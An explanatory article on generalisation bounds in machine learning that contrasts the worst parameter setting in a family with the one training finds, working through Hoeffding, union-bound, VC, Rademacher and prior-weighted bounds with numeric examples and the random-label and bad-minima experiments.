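# Worst-case and typical-case generalisation bounds: the supremum over a parameter family and the parameters that training finds

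## What does a generalisation bound promise, and for which parameters?

In machine learning, a generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee on how much worse a trained model does on new data than on its training examples. Statistical learning theory has produced such guarantees since the work of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970. A bound holds with a stated probability, because the training examples are a random sample and may be unrepresentative. It also holds for a stated set of models, which may be a single model or an enormous family from which training picks one. Much of the dispute over whether these bounds apply usefully to modern neural networks is about this set of models.

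### Training as a choice from a family

Supervised learning uses inputs labelled with the right answers to find a rule that gives the right answers on new inputs. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, opens with a simple example. A teacher wants to use a student's average homework grade, on a scale of 100, to predict whether the student will pass the final exam. The rule predicts that students above a threshold grade will pass and the rest will fail.

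The threshold θ is the rule's only parameter, and each value of θ fixes one predictor. The parameter family Θ is the set of all values the teacher would consider, say the whole numbers from 0 to 100. For a neural network, θ is a list of millions or billions of numbers, and Θ contains every such list that the architecture allows. Training takes n examples (for the teacher, last year's students and their exam results) and returns one member of Θ, the trained solution θ̂.

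A loss function puts a number on each mistake. The usual one for classification, the zero-one loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Other choices weigh mistakes differently: in Seldin's example of a fire alarm, a false alarm costs 2,000 Danish kroner and a missed fire 3,000,000. The bounds below need only a loss that stays between 0 and 1. Two averages of the loss matter:

- The training error L̂(θ) is the average loss of θ on the n training examples.
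- The population error L(θ) is the expected loss of θ on a new example from the same source.

The teacher can compute the training error of any threshold, but not its population error, which concerns students who have not enrolled yet. The generalisation gap is L(θ) − L̂(θ), and a positive gap means that the rule has a lower error on last year's students than on the population.

Suppose the teacher has records of 100 students and considers only four thresholds. With invented figures, the errors might come out like this:

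| Threshold θ | Training error | Population error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 22% | 26% | 4 |
| 50 | 18% | 21% | 3 |
| 60 | 25% | 24% | −1 |
| 85 | 41% | 50% | 9 |

Minimising the training error gives θ̂ = 50, which has a gap of 3 points. The supremum of the gap over the family (its least upper bound, which for a finite set is the maximum) is 9 points. This gap occurs at the threshold 85, which no sensible teacher would adopt, but a bound on the supremum must still allow for it.

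### One parameter setting, fixed in advance

The easiest guarantee covers a single θ that nobody chose by looking at the data. Say the teacher uses 50 out of habit. Each student's loss is then like the flip of a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability L(50), and the training error is the average of n independent flips. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, limits how far such an average can stray from its expectation:

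P( L(θ) − L̂(θ) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

Calling the right-hand side δ and solving for ε turns this into a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

L(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The inequality assumes that the examples are independent and that new examples come from the same distribution as the old ones. Seldin illustrates a failure of the second assumption with a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to tweets, where the inequality is no longer guaranteed to hold.

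The most common use of this bound is on a held-out set, a batch of labelled examples that played no part in choosing the parameters. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln(1/δ)/20,000) ≈ 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. So if a classifier makes 8% errors on the held-out set, one can state with 95% confidence that its population error is at most about 9.2%. A two-sided bound replaces 1/δ by 2/δ, which widens the margin to about 1.4 points. The margin depends only weakly on δ, and lowering δ to one in a million widens the one-sided margin to just 2.6 points. It depends more strongly on the number of examples, and with only 100 it is 12 points at δ = 0.05.

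Nagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), explains why a theorem about a fixed θ applies to a network that has just been trained. The held-out examples are independent of the training examples, so once training has finished, θ̂ can be treated as a constant when the held-out examples are drawn, and the held-out losses are independent draws from one distribution. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a network with a billion parameters gets the same 1.2 points as the teacher's threshold. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same two-step reasoning for language models. It fixes a threshold on one batch of calibration data and then, treating that threshold as given, applies Hoeffding's inequality to the losses on separate test data.

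A test-set guarantee holds only if the test set is not used to choose the model. Seldin describes a practitioner who tests one method, is unhappy with the result, trains a neural network instead, and adopts it because it does better on the same test set. The network's test error is a biased estimate because the practitioner used the test set to select the network.

This certificate is tight and easy to compute, and *Basics of generalization theory*, a chapter from a Princeton course text on deep learning, grants that an experimenter can hold data out and do without the theory. But held-out labels cost money, and they don't explain why training found a good solution. Explaining this is one of several uses people have for bounds, and for it theorists want a guarantee that starts from the training error.

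### Where "for all" stands

Hoeffding's inequality cannot validly be applied to θ̂ and the training sample, and an example from Seldin shows how wrong the resulting bound can be. A learner has to predict from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, the learner sees n random draws from them, and the family contains every possible assignment of "even" or "odd" to ID numbers. Some member of the family therefore has zero training error. On students outside the sample, who make up at least half of the total, that member does no better than chance, so its expected error is at least 1/4. With n = 10,000, wrongly applying Hoeffding's inequality would give an error bound of 1.2%.

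What went wrong is a matter of the order of two phrases. Write ε for the allowed gap, and compare:

- **Statement A.** For each θ in Θ: with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of θ is at most ε.
- **Statement B.** With probability at least 1 − δ: for all θ in Θ, the gap of θ is at most ε.

Hoeffding's inequality proves A. Nagarajan explains the difference between A and B using sets of bad samples. Each θ has its own set of samples on which its training error is misleadingly low. A limits the probability of each set to δ, but doesn't determine which samples are in which set. Suppose there are 20 equally likely samples and 20 parameter settings, where setting 1 has a large gap only on sample 1, setting 2 only on sample 2, and so on. Every setting is fine on 19 of the 20 samples, so A holds with δ = 0.05. But on every sample some setting has a large gap, so B always fails. An algorithm that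 returns setting 1 on sample 1, setting 2 on sample 2, and so on will have a large gap on every sample.

That algorithm is artificial, but ordinary training has a similar tendency. It looks for parameters with low training error, and parameters can have low training error because their error on the sample happens to be lower than their true error. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck and be chosen.

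Statement B repairs the argument, because it holds for every member of Θ at once and θ̂ is a member, whichever one it turns out to be. This property, training error close to population error for the whole family simultaneously, is uniform convergence. In symbols it rests on an inequality that Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, rightly call trivial:

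L(θ̂) ≤ L̂(θ̂) + sup over θ in Θ of [ L(θ) − L̂(θ) ].

The trained solution's gap cannot exceed the largest gap in the family, so any upper limit on the supremum also limits the gap at θ̂. Proving such a limit requires no knowledge of how training works, but the limit needs a larger ε than Hoeffding's inequality allows for one θ. For a finite family, the union bound (the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities) shows how much larger ε must be.

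### Three things that "worst case" can mean

People call such guarantees "worst-case", and the phrase can refer to the sample, the parameters or the source of the data.

An unlucky sample is one that misrepresents its source. In Seldin's example, a fair coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row, and anyone who sees only those flips will draw the wrong conclusion, whatever method of analysis they use. A bound of the kind above does not cover this case. It holds for all but a fraction δ of samples, and anything may happen on that fraction.

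The worst parameter setting is the member of Θ with the largest gap on the sample actually drawn. Its gap is the supremum in the inequality above, and in the teacher's table the worst setting was the threshold 85. Uniform bounds cover this setting, and in the debate about neural networks "worst-case bound" normally means a bound that does so.

The worst data distribution is the one for which the guarantee is hardest to meet. Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution, because its formula uses nothing about the distribution except that losses lie between 0 and 1. That generality can make it loose even for one fixed θ. On 10,000 held-out examples, the measured error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points for a rule that is wrong half the time and 0.1 points for a rule that is wrong 1% of the time, but Hoeffding's inequality gives both the same margin of 1.2 points. *Basics of generalization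 theory* makes the broader criticism that the simplest uniform bounds also hold for every distribution, whereas deep networks seem to work by exploiting particular properties of their data, such as the fact that all patches of an image can be processed in much the same way.

A bound can be worst-case over distributions, over parameters, or over both. A held-out certificate holds for any distribution but concerns one parameter setting. A uniform bound may use detailed facts about one distribution and still take the supremum over all of Θ, so removing the worst case over distributions does not by itself remove the worst case over parameters. Nagarajan writes the version for all distributions with "for every distribution" in front of the probability and "for all θ" inside it, and uses the term uniform convergence only for the parameters.

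### A small gap is not a small error

Uniform convergence does deliver something beyond the gap. Let θ* be the member of Θ with the lowest population error, and suppose θ̂ minimises the training error. The lecture notes *Generalization*, from a course on the theory of neural networks, split the difference between them into three terms:

L(θ̂) − L(θ*) = [L(θ̂) − L̂(θ̂)] + [L̂(θ̂) − L̂(θ*)] + [L̂(θ*) − L(θ*)].

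The middle term is zero or negative, because nothing in Θ has lower training error than θ̂. Each of the other two is at most the supremum of the absolute gap. So the trained solution is worse than the best available one by at most twice that supremum. (For the last term Hoeffding's inequality is already enough, since θ* does not depend on the sample.)

The best function in a family may still be poor, and no bound on the gap can prevent that. If the teacher's family contains only the threshold 0, which passes practically everyone, the gap will be tiny and the predictions useless. Ebtekar and colleagues give the general reason, a "no free lunch" theorem, which they prove by counting. Take functions that assign one of k labels to each of N inputs, and suppose the learner has seen the labels of n inputs. Then k^(N−n) functions agree with the data, and for any unseen input, each of the k labels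 is the answer under k^(N−n−1) of them. The data alone therefore favour no label. In their example there are 19 inputs and 19 labels, and the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit, and some 15 quintillion of them give any particular label to the input 0. Most people would guess the identity function, which belongs to a family of 361 straight lines (in arithmetic modulo 19). But a family of 361 cubics also contains a function that fits all three points, and that function sends 0 to 9. The two families are the same size, so a bound that depends only on size protects both equally well against a large gap. If the true function is the identity, though, the cubics will underfit most samples, so even their training error will be high, and the same will happen to the straight lines if the true function is that cubic. Learning theory gives a reason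 to choose a small family, but no way to decide which one. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) repeats the standard objection that the theorem in its usual form relies on a uniform distribution, which real data are unlikely to follow, so it has little bearing on practice. This is a fair reason to be less pessimistic, but it doesn't refute the theorem's logic, because knowing that real data are not uniform is already an assumption from outside the sample.

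## Why is the guarantee stated for the worst of a finite set of parameters?

The margin that uniform convergence needs depends on how many parameter settings training could choose from. *Is Learning Feasible?* (Abu-Mostafa, 2012) uses coins to show why. The probability that a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row is about 0.1%, but if you toss 1,000 fair coins ten times each, the probability that at least one of them lands heads every time is over 60%.

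If heads counts as a right answer, each coin is a classifier that guesses at random, with a population error of 50%, and its ten tosses are its results on ten training examples. Training picks the coin with the most heads. More often than not, this coin has a training error of zero and a gap of 50 points. For a coin named in advance, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of such a gap by e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. This bound holds for each of the 1,000 coins separately, but it doesn't carry over to the coin that training picks, because that choice depends on the tosses.

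Seldin attributes the failure to selection, which breaks the symmetry between training examples and new ones. If θ is fixed in advance, a training example can be swapped with a new one without changing θ, so the expected training error equals the population error. But swapping the two before training may change θ̂. Each of the n losses of θ̂ therefore depends on the whole sample, and Hoeffding's inequality requires independent losses.

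### From one candidate to all of them

To cover every candidate at once, let Θ be a finite family with |Θ| members, fixed before the sample is drawn. A sample is bad for θ if the gap L(θ) − L̂(θ) is at least ε on that sample.

1. Hoeffding's inequality applies to each θ separately, since each is fixed: P(the sample is bad for θ) ≤ exp(−2nε²).
2. The supremum of the gap over Θ reaches ε exactly when the sample is bad for at least one member. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most the sum of the |Θ| separate probabilities, so P(sup of the gap ≥ ε) ≤ |Θ| exp(−2nε²).
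3. Set the right-hand side equal to δ, take logarithms and solve for ε.

The result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all θ in Θ at once,

L(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + √( (ln|Θ| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

This bound differs from the bound for one θ only in the term ln|Θ|, which grows slowly with the size of Θ. Goel (2025), in *Application*, considers a spam filter that picks one keyword from a dictionary of 5,000 and marks every email containing it as spam. About 2,440 labelled emails are enough for 95% confidence that every rule's training error is within 5 percentage points of its population error, in either direction (which replaces 1/δ by 2/δ). If the filter uses pairs of keywords instead, there are about 12.5 million rules, 2,500 times as many, but about 4,000 emails are enough.

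The proof does not depend on how training selects a parameter, so the bound holds for any selection rule. The rule may minimise the training error, stop early, follow a random seed or even search for the member with the largest gap on the sample.

The bound does require a list of candidates that doesn't depend on the data. A training run that saves 1,000 checkpoints produces a finite set, but every checkpoint depends on the training data, so step 1 fails on those data. Step 1 does hold on a held-out set. If 20 trained networks are compared on 10,000 held-out examples and the best is kept, the margin for the winner at δ = 0.05 is 1.7 percentage points, against 1.2 for a single network. Reusing a held-out set to choose among a few finished models is therefore fairly harmless, provided that the bound accounts for the number of models compared.

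Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, points out that the 95% describes the procedure before sampling. So it does not follow, after seeing the data, that this particular θ̂, with its observed training error of 8%, has a 95% probability of a population error below 8% plus the margin. Drawing a conclusion about this θ̂ takes a further step, such as arguing that either the bound holds or something exceptional has happened, and that it is reasonable to rule out the exceptional. The same caveat applies to held-out certificates.

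Step 2 requires the family to be finite. Each candidate adds the same positive number, exp(−2nε²), to the bound on the probability, so with infinitely many candidates the bound is infinite for any n and ε, and therefore useless.

### The bound with 60,000 examples

The margins below are for several families with n = 60,000 (the number of training images in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits) and δ = 0.05.

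| Family | ln of its size | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One setting, fixed in advance | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 candidates | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| Network with 75,958 binary weights | 52,650 | 66 |
| Same network, 32-bit weights | 1,684,802 | 375 |

Choosing among 1,000 candidates adds less than half a point to the margin, which is close to the real effect of chance. If 1,000 independent fair coins are tossed 60,000 times each, the highest share of heads exceeds one half by at least 0.8 points in about 5% of trials. For the network with binary weights (each weight is +1 or −1), the margin is 66 points, so the guarantee is valid but too weak to be useful. The margin grows to 94 points with two bits per weight and 115 with three. Since no gap can exceed 100 points, the bound is vacuous for weights of three bits or more, including 32-bit weights.

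With 60,000 examples, a margin of 5 points requires ln|Θ| to be at most 297, which corresponds to 428 binary weights. The network with 75,958 binary weights would need about 10.5 million examples for the same margin. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) shows that, for networks with binary weights and on-off neurons, the classical bound requires a number of samples roughly proportional to the number of weights.

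The finite-class bound in the birthday example is correct but useless. The family has 2^(2n) members, and Seldin notes that its finite-class margin is above 80 percentage points, which is consistent with the true expected error of at least 25%.

The error limit improves somewhat for an interpolating solution, meaning one with zero training error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the proof is then easier, because it only has to rule out that a bad candidate makes no mistakes on the training examples, rather than estimate every candidate's error. A candidate with a population error above ε gets all n examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, and the union bound multiplies this by |Θ|. The error limit drops to 0.02% for 1,000 candidates, but it is 58% for the binary network and 100% to many decimal places for the 32-bit network.

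### How an infinite family becomes finite

Real-valued weights form a continuum, so theorists need a way to replace an infinite Θ with a finite list. The crudest way is to round the weights. If a computer stores each of d weights in b bits, there are at most 2^(db) settings, and ln|Θ| is at most d·b·ln 2. The lecture slides in MIT's *Theories of Generalization* (2003) call this a cheat. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) argues instead that a network is a program on a computer and so always belongs to a finite family. This seems factually right, but the count in the table shows that finiteness alone gives only a weak bound.

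Rounding works better when combined with a limit on the number of nonzero weights. If only k of d weights may be nonzero, specifying a model means naming those k weights and giving their b-bit values, so ln|Θ| is less than k(ln d + b·ln 2). This bound grows in proportion to k but only logarithmically in d. A linear model with 75,958 features, ten of them with nonzero 32-bit weights, has a margin of about 5 percentage points with 60,000 examples.

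#### Covering nets

Rounding ignores the fact that neighbouring parameter settings behave alike. A covering net uses it. Suppose the loss is K-Lipschitz in the parameters, which means that moving θ by a distance r changes the loss on any example by at most K·r. Choose a finite set of points, the net, such that every θ in Θ lies within r of some net point θ′. Moving from θ to θ′ changes the population error by at most K·r and the training error by at most K·r, so

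L(θ) − L̂(θ) ≤ [L(θ′) − L̂(θ′)] + 2Kr.

The net is finite and doesn't depend on the data, so the finite-class bound applies to it. Writing N for the number of net points, the margin for the whole infinite family is

2Kr + √( (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The first term is the discretisation error, often written 2Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant (K here) and ε is the scale of the net (r here). A finer net reduces this error but has more points. Covering a ball of radius R in d dimensions takes at most (3R/r)^d points, so ln N is at most d·ln(3R/r). With K = R = 1, r = 0.005 and 60,000 examples, the margin is about 8 percentage points for a model with 100 parameters, including 1 from discretisation, and about 200 for a model with 75,958 parameters.

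Refining the net therefore adds little to the bound, since r sits inside a logarithm, while the dimension d multiplies the whole term. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) extends its finite-class bound to neural networks by covering them with small balls in this way. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, sketch the same argument for a fixed parameter set, and call the resulting guarantees vacuous for deep networks when the set is the full parameter space. The argument also requires a Lipschitz loss, and the zero-one loss isn't Lipschitz because it jumps from 0 to 1. The usual remedy is a ramp loss, which slopes from 1 down to 0 and is never smaller than the zero-one loss, so a bound on the expected ramp loss also bounds the error rate.

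#### Counting labellings

For classification, neither rounding nor a Lipschitz loss is needed. The teacher's threshold can be any real number. If no student in the sample has a grade between 61.2 and 61.3, those two thresholds make the same predictions on the sample and have the same training error. With 60,000 students who all have different grades, the infinitely many thresholds produce only 60,001 patterns of pass and fail. The sample can help us choose between patterns, but not between thresholds that produce the same pattern, and in Seldin's account a choice that doesn't use the sample introduces no bias.

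Two thresholds that agree on the sample may still differ in population error, so Seldin's proof introduces a ghost sample, an imaginary second sample of n examples. If some θ has a gap of ε on the real sample, then with probability at least one half its error on the ghost sample exceeds its training error by at least ε/2. So it is enough to show that no θ has very different errors on the two samples. The two samples can be drawn together as 2n examples and then split at random into halves. The family produces finitely many patterns on these 2n examples, and for any single pattern a random split rarely puts many more of the mistakes in one half than in the other. The proof then applies the union bound over patterns instead of parameters.

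The growth function m(n) is the largest number of patterns that the family can produce on any n inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every θ has a gap of at most √( 8 ln(2m(2n)/δ) / n ). For the real-valued threshold and 60,000 students, this is 4.5 points. That is nine times the margin for one fixed threshold, mostly because the proof uses loose constants. The guarantee is still far from vacuous, even though the family is infinite.

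The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) summarises the growth function, which is hard to compute for most families. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in all possible ways. A threshold can label one student either way, but it can't pass the weaker of two students while failing the stronger, so its VC dimension is 1. For linear classifiers with d inputs, the VC dimension is d + 1. When n is larger than the VC dimension v, Sauer's lemma limits the growth function to (en/v)^v, where e ≈ 2.718. The logarithm of the growth function is then at most v·ln(en/v), so v measures the size of the family as ln|Θ| did before. Lampert (2018), in *Statistical Machine Learning*, notes that the resulting bound is non-trivial only when there are more examples than v.

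The VC dimension can be infinite even for a family with one parameter. An example is sin(αx), which classifies a number x by the sign of the sine. For any number of suitably placed points, varying α produces every possible labelling. Sterkenburg describes the fundamental theorem of statistical learning theory, under which a family of binary classifiers has uniform convergence for every data distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite. For a network of d weights with on-off neurons, Lampert gives an upper bound of order d·ln d on the VC dimension. The VC dimension is therefore finite and uniform convergence will hold with enough data, but the resulting generalisation bound is vacuous for a network with more weights than examples.

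### Rademacher complexity

The growth function looks at the worst possible set of inputs, as well as at every parameter setting. Rademacher complexity keeps the supremum over parameters and replaces the worst inputs by the examples actually drawn. Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss of θ on the i-th training example, and let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent coin flips that come up +1 or −1 with equal probability. The empirical Rademacher complexity of Θ on the sample is

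Rad(Θ) = E_σ [ sup over θ in Θ of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) ].

It measures how well the best-suited member of the family can match its losses to random signs. A family with one member scores 0, because the signs average out. A family that can produce every pattern of zeros and ones as its losses scores 1/2, by having a loss of 1 wherever the sign is + and 0 wherever it is −. The bound that goes with it, as the lecture notes *Generalization* state it, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all θ at once:

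L(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + 2 Rad(Θ) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

At the score of 1/2 the middle term is already 100 points.

For finite sets there is a simple limit, usually known as Massart's lemma. If all losses lie between −B and B, then

Rad(Θ) ≤ B √( 2 ln|Θ| / n ).

The proof uses the union bound again, this time inside an expectation. Write X(θ) for the average (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ). For any s > 0, the exponential of s times the largest X(θ) is at most the sum of exp(s·X(θ)) over all θ, and each term of the sum has an expectation of at most exp(s²B²/(2n)). Taking logarithms gives Rad(Θ) ≤ ln|Θ|/s + sB²/(2n), and minimising the right-hand side over s gives Massart's bound. The argument uses only the loss patterns on the sample, so |Θ| can be replaced by the number of distinct patterns. This is how the growth function and the VC dimension fit into the same framework.

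For losses between 0 and 1, we can take B = 1/2, because subtracting 1/2 from every loss leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged. With 1,000 candidates and 60,000 examples, the complexity term is then 1.5 percentage points and the confidence term is 1.7. The total of 3.2 is worse than the 0.9 from the plain finite-class bound, so the Rademacher bound is a poor choice for a short list. It is more useful for infinite families whose members constrain one another. For linear functions with a weight vector of length at most W, applied to inputs of length at most R, the Rademacher complexity is at most WR/√n, which does not depend on the number of weights.

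### Where the union bound is loose

The union bound adds up the probabilities of the bad events as though no sample were ever bad for two candidates at once. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech stress that the bad samples of different hypotheses can overlap tremendously, and Lampert calls the union bound "usually overly pessimistic". For a list of 1,000 copies of the same threshold, the formula allows a gap of 0.9 points, although 0.5 would be enough because all the copies are the same. The bound is much tighter for independent candidates. If 1,000 of them each have a 0.005% chance of a bad sample, the union bound gives 5% for at least one, and the exact figure is 4.9%. How loose the bound is therefore depends on how similar the candidates' mistakes are, and two networks that differ slightly in one weight make nearly the same mistakes. Nets, labelling counts and Rademacher complexity all remove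 part of this looseness by treating similar candidates as one.

The finite-class bound is wasteful in another respect, which is that it gives every candidate the same margin, however implausible the candidate. In Seldin's terms, δ is a budget for things going wrong, and the proof splits it into |Θ| equal shares. Nothing forces the shares to be equal. Assign each θ a weight P(θ) ≥ 0, with weights that sum to at most 1, and allow the sample to be bad for θ with probability P(θ)·δ. The union bound adds these up to at most δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ, for all θ at once,

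L(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + √( (ln(1/P(θ)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Equal weights of 1/|Θ| give the earlier bound. Suppose instead that the experimenter gives a favourite among 1,000 candidates half the allowed failure probability and divides the rest equally among the others. With 60,000 examples, the favourite's margin falls from 0.91 points to 0.55, while the margin of each of the others rises only to 0.94, so a wrong guess about the favourite widens the margin by just 0.03 points.

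The weights, or prior, must be fixed before the data arrive. Someone who chose them afterwards would put all the weight on θ̂, which makes ln(1/P(θ̂)) = 0 and gives the single-setting bound that failed for the luckiest coin. Any prior fixed in advance gives a valid bound, but one that fits the problem badly makes the bound loose.

With weights, the family can also be infinite, as long as its members can be listed one after another. Seldin's example is the set of all decision trees of any depth. A tree of depth k has 2^k leaves, each labelled yes or no, and Seldin counts 2^(2^k) trees of that depth. If depth k gets a share 1/2^(k+1) of the budget, divided equally among its trees, the shares add up to the whole budget. With 60,000 examples, a single guarantee then covers all the trees, with a margin of 1 point at depth 3, about 8 at depth 10 and about 44 at depth 15.

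A natural way to choose a prior is to give more weight to parameters with shorter descriptions. Suppose a code fixed in advance describes θ in c bits, and no codeword is the beginning of another. Then the weights P(θ) = 2^(−c) sum to at most 1, and ln(1/P(θ)) = c·ln 2. The limit of 428 bits, for 60,000 examples and a margin of 5 points, now applies only to the description of the parameters that training returns, and the family around them can be as large as one likes. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) uses code length this way in a bound that also allows each piece of data to depend on earlier ones. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* argues that one should ask which hypotheses are likely in advance instead of counting them. Its bounds are often tighter for larger models, even though those models can represent more functions.

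The result also suggests training by minimising the sum of the training error and the margin. Structural risk minimisation is a version of this rule that puts the weights on nested families. Sterkenburg uses it to defend a form of Occam's razor, arguing that whoever wants the guarantee has to trade some fit for simplicity, even if the truth isn't simple. The argument seems sound for simplicity as a property of families. It gives less support to any particular idea of which single predictors are simple, because a prior could just as validly put most of its weight on the most complicated one.

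Weighting the settings by a prior gives each θ̂ its own margin, so a poor setting's wide margin no longer loosens the guarantee for a good one. But this helps only if the prior, chosen before the data are seen, favours the settings that training finds. A prior that treats all 32-bit settings of the 75,958-parameter network alike still gives a margin of 375 percentage points, whatever training finds. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from single settings to distributions over settings.

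## How far is the worst parameter setting from the one that training finds?

Suppose that the network with 75,958 binary weights, whose finite-class margin was 66 points, turns out to have a gap of 2 points on held-out data. The bound is then 64 points larger than this network needed. The excess can arise in two places, which follow from a chain of inequalities:

gap of θ̂ ≤ largest gap in Θ ≤ stated bound.

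The left-hand inequality is always true, and the right-hand one holds for all but a fraction δ of samples. Subtracting gives

stated bound − gap of θ̂ = [stated bound − largest gap in Θ] + [largest gap in Θ − gap of θ̂].

The first bracket is the looseness of the bound on the worst member, and the second is the distance from the trained solution's gap to the worst member's. A sharper proof can reduce the looseness, but no valid uniform bound over Θ can go below the largest gap in Θ. If most of the excess is distance, a theorist has to shrink the family or use facts about how training chooses parameters. Measuring θ̂ on held-out data doesn't show whether most of the excess is looseness or distance, because it gives only the gap at θ̂, the left end of the chain.

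### A family of 1,000 classifiers

Suppose 1,000 classifiers are fixed in advance and make their mistakes independently of one another, and training picks the one with the lowest error on n = 1,000 training examples. At δ = 0.05 the finite-class bound is √((ln 1,000 + ln 20)/2,000), or 7.0 percentage points.

Suppose first that every classifier has a population error of 10%. The training errors scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of 0.95 points, and the lowest of the 1,000 is usually about 3 points too low. Training picks the classifier with the lowest training error, which also has the largest gap because all the population errors are equal. The trained classifier is therefore the worst case, and the remaining 4 points of the bound are all looseness. A little of this comes from requiring 95% confidence, since the largest gap exceeds about 3.5 points in 5% of samples. Most of the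 rest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same margin whatever the error rate. If the 1,000 classifiers were wrong half the time, the largest gap would exceed about 6 points in 5% of samples, which is close to the bound.

If one classifier instead has a population error of 2% and the others stay at 10%, the good classifier makes about 20 mistakes on the sample and the luckiest of the others about 70, so training almost always picks the good one. Because this choice doesn't depend on luck, the good classifier's gap is like that of a classifier chosen in advance. It can be positive or negative and is typically under half a point. The largest gap in the family is still about 3 points, but it belongs to a classifier that training does not pick.

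If the family instead consists of 1,000 copies of the 2% classifier, the formula still gives 7.0 points, although every copy has the same gap.

| Family of 1,000 | Stated bound | Largest gap | Gap of θ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, all with 10% error | 7.0 | about 3 | about 3 |
| Independent, one with 2% error, the rest 10% | 7.0 | about 3 | within 0.5 of zero |
| Copies of one classifier with 2% error | 7.0 | within 0.5 of zero | within 0.5 of zero |

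Measuring only θ̂ gives the same numbers for the family with one good classifier and the family of copies. But the distance between θ̂ and the worst parameter setting accounts for about 3 of the 7 points in the first family and none in the second.

In this example, training finds the parameter setting with the largest generalisation gap when the candidates are about equally good and chance decides between them. This is reassuring when one candidate is clearly better than the rest, but not for a network that can reach zero training error in many ways. These interpolating solutions all have zero training error, so the generalisation gap of each one equals its population error. Measuring how far θ̂ is from the worst of them requires searching for solutions with high population error.

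### Random labels

The best-known experiment on what large networks can fit is in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with either the true training labels or random ones. With the true labels, an Inception network of 1,649,402 parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images, without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights. With random labels, it again reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing achieves, so the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 14 points to 90.

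Fitting the random labels required no changes to the training settings and increased training time by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, with a million random labels from 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network got 95.2% of the training labels right. With only some of the CIFAR10 labels corrupted, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels.

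The family, the algorithm and the number of examples are the same with true and random labels. Any valid bound that depends only on these must therefore allow a gap of 90 points, even with true labels. The Rademacher complexity bound is also vacuous, because a family that fits random labels perfectly has a complexity close to the maximum of 1/2.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the random-label experiment is evidence against the idea that training reaches only a small part of Θ and that a bound for that part would be tight. If the reachable part were simple enough for uniform convergence, training error there would be close to population error. Population error on random labels has to be high, so training error would have to be high too, but it was near zero. They add that this doesn't contradict the classical theorem, which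 makes a simple family necessary for a guarantee that holds under every distribution. A complex family may still do well on the particular distributions people care about.

A network that has memorised random labels gets about 90% of the true labels wrong on both the training and test sets, so its gap on the real data is close to zero. Its large gap is on a different data source, the one with random labels. The experiment is decisive against bounds that ignore the labels, but it doesn't give an example of a parameter setting in Θ that fits the real training labels and fails on new real images.

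Real labels can also be noisy, which raises the gap of θ̂. If even the best possible classifier is wrong with probability q, an interpolating solution has zero training error and a population error of at least q, so its gap is at least q however much data there is. Sterkenburg and colleagues, drawing on work by Mikhail Belkin, conclude that bounds on the gap are then vacuous. That seems too strong if "vacuous" means exceeding the largest possible error. With q = 10%, a bound of 12 points would guarantee a population error of at most 12%, which would be excellent. The argument does show that 10 of those 12 points are part of the true gap, not slack in the bound.

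### Bad solutions that fit the real labels

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) produced the missing kind of network by training in two stages. First, they made several copies of each training image, blanked out a random subset of the pixels in each copy, gave every copy a random label, and trained until the network had memorised these labels. Then they started from those parameters and trained on the original images with the correct labels, using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting the parameters step by step on small batches of examples.

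Training reached 100% training accuracy both from an ordinary random start and after this detour. On CIFAR10, a ResNet18 reached a test accuracy of 84.8% from the random start and 56.0% after the detour. Across four architectures and four datasets, the detour lowered test accuracy by up to 40%. The largest gap between training and test accuracy for ResNet18 on the real CIFAR10 data is therefore at least about 44 points, and no valid uniform bound over all its parameter settings can be smaller than that.

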